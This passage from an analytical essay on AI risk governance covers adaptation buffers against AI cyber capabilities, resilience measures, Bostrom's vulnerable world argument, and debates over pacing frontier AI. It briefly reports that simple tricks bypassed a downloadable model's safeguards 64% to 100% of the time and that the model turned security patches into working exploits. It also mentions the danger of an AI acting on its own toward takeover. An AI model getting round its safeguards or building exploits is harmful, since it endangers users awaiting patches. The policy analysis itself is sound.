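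Defenders used one such buffer in 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, GLM-5.3 arrived, and it could also build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in this conclusion, but the US government's AI testing center also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable downloadable model for cyberattacks.

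Publishing the fix for a security flaw can help attackers exploit it before users are protected. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Defenders can therefore have only days to protect users from a flaw they have already found, however far downloadable models lag behind the leading ones. In October, disclosures of critical flaws became so frequent that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that emergency responders were under strain, but sees their work as a sign that the system was functioning.

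Half a year is enough time to patch a browser or buy respirators, but not to replace old industrial controls or refit the ventilation of a country's buildings. Defenders would have to start the slower projects well before the first dangerous model exists, so forecasting is at least as important as delaying releases.

Toner acknowledges that very fast progress could make the buffer too short, especially if several new threats appeared within a few years. She also doesn't intend the idea for AI takeover. A buffer works when a company has a capability for a while before criminals do, but the danger from a system that acts on its own begins with the first company to build it.

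### Adapting to AI that is already in use

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* summarizes three kinds of measures that Jamie Bernardi and colleagues propose for dangerous capabilities that have already spread. For example, against AI-written emails that trick people into giving up their passwords, visible prosecutions could discourage fraud (avoidance), spam filters could stop the emails (defense), and insurance could repay victims (remedy). Institutions would have to keep identifying new risks, designing responses and carrying them out.

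The model for this is road safety. Deaths rose as people bought more cars, then began to fall around 1970 even though the number of cars kept growing. Seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drunk driving all helped.

That example is encouraging for fraud but worrying for pandemics, because drivers and lawmakers learned from a very large number of separate crashes over many decades, and no single crash could have stopped them from learning. An engineered pandemic might be the first event of its kind and still kill millions. Remedies also help little once victims are dead or a government has fallen. Adaptation therefore suits threats that cause many small harms before a large one. Other threats need defenses based on exercises, near misses and accidents.

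### Central control

Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that some inventions might leave no time to adapt. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but one could be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, at least a few would use one.

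By destruction he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today. He thinks two abilities would be needed to prevent it:

- Governments could stop almost any individual from carrying out a forbidden act. Bostrom illustrates this with a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officers to suspicious behavior.
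- Countries could reliably enforce agreements with each other, so that none of them starts a ruinous war or arms race.

Bostrom doesn't recommend building such a system now, and he recognizes that it could produce a permanent tyranny. He argues only that if a black ball exists and defenses can't cap its harm, prevention has to work almost every time. If a billion people were able to act and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, there would be 1,000 attempts a year, and stopping 99.9% of them would still let one through.

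The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI are much narrower. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, for governments and industry to manage the pace of development together, and for cooperation with China on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would also require risk assessments and outside testing and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei rejects a full pause as unworkable and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

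These rules would apply to a few companies with enormous data centers rather than to everyone with a computer. Toner's objection to permanent control is much weaker here, since she considers policies aimed at the most advanced systems more realistic. But the rules wouldn't keep existing capabilities from spreading. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the best available models within a year.

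Slowing only the leading companies could shorten the adaptation buffer. Suppose they reach a dangerous cyber capability three months late, but developers of downloadable models reach it on the original date. A buffer of six or seven months would then shrink to three or four. If those developers learn mainly by copying the leading companies, they will slow down too and the buffer will stay the same. Slowing the leading companies might still reduce the risk of takeover, because they would have more time to examine each system.

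Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the AI race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that major developers backed the September essay, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. A law that gives decisions about pace to independent regulators would answer part of Karpf's objection, but those regulators would need expertise that is now mostly inside the companies.

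### Facts and power

These camps disagree partly about facts that people can investigate. Kokotajlo and Davidson differ on how much a six-month lead is worth. Buterin and Yudkowsky differ on whether anyone will install defenses before a disaster. The case for permanent controls depends on capabilities spreading slowly, and the cybersecurity figures are evidence against that. Researchers can measure the gap between closed and downloadable models, repair times and the share of buildings with clean air, although none of these numbers can settle what a far more capable AI would do.

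Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. Suppose central control reduced the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% but added a 0.5% yearly chance of permanent dictatorship. Central control would be worthwhile only if the dictatorship were less than twice as bad as the catastrophe, and people can't settle that by measurement. Seizure of power also lacks a reliable cap, so this policy would replace part of one uncapped risk with another.

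Buterin and Kokotajlo are closer on this point than on the military questions. Both oppose a plan in which one AI wins the race and everyone depends on its goodwill. Kokotajlo wants countries to govern AI jointly, with no single ruler, much like the permanent members of the UN Security Council. One commenter replied that each of those members can veto any decision, so the same arrangement could block the agreement it was meant to enforce. Buterin supports slowing AI through a treaty on advanced chips, but only if it also binds armed forces, because an exemption would leave the most powerful systems with the organizations best able to use them to seize power. He also notes that chips whose security outsiders can verify would help defend computers and check that countries comply with the treaty.
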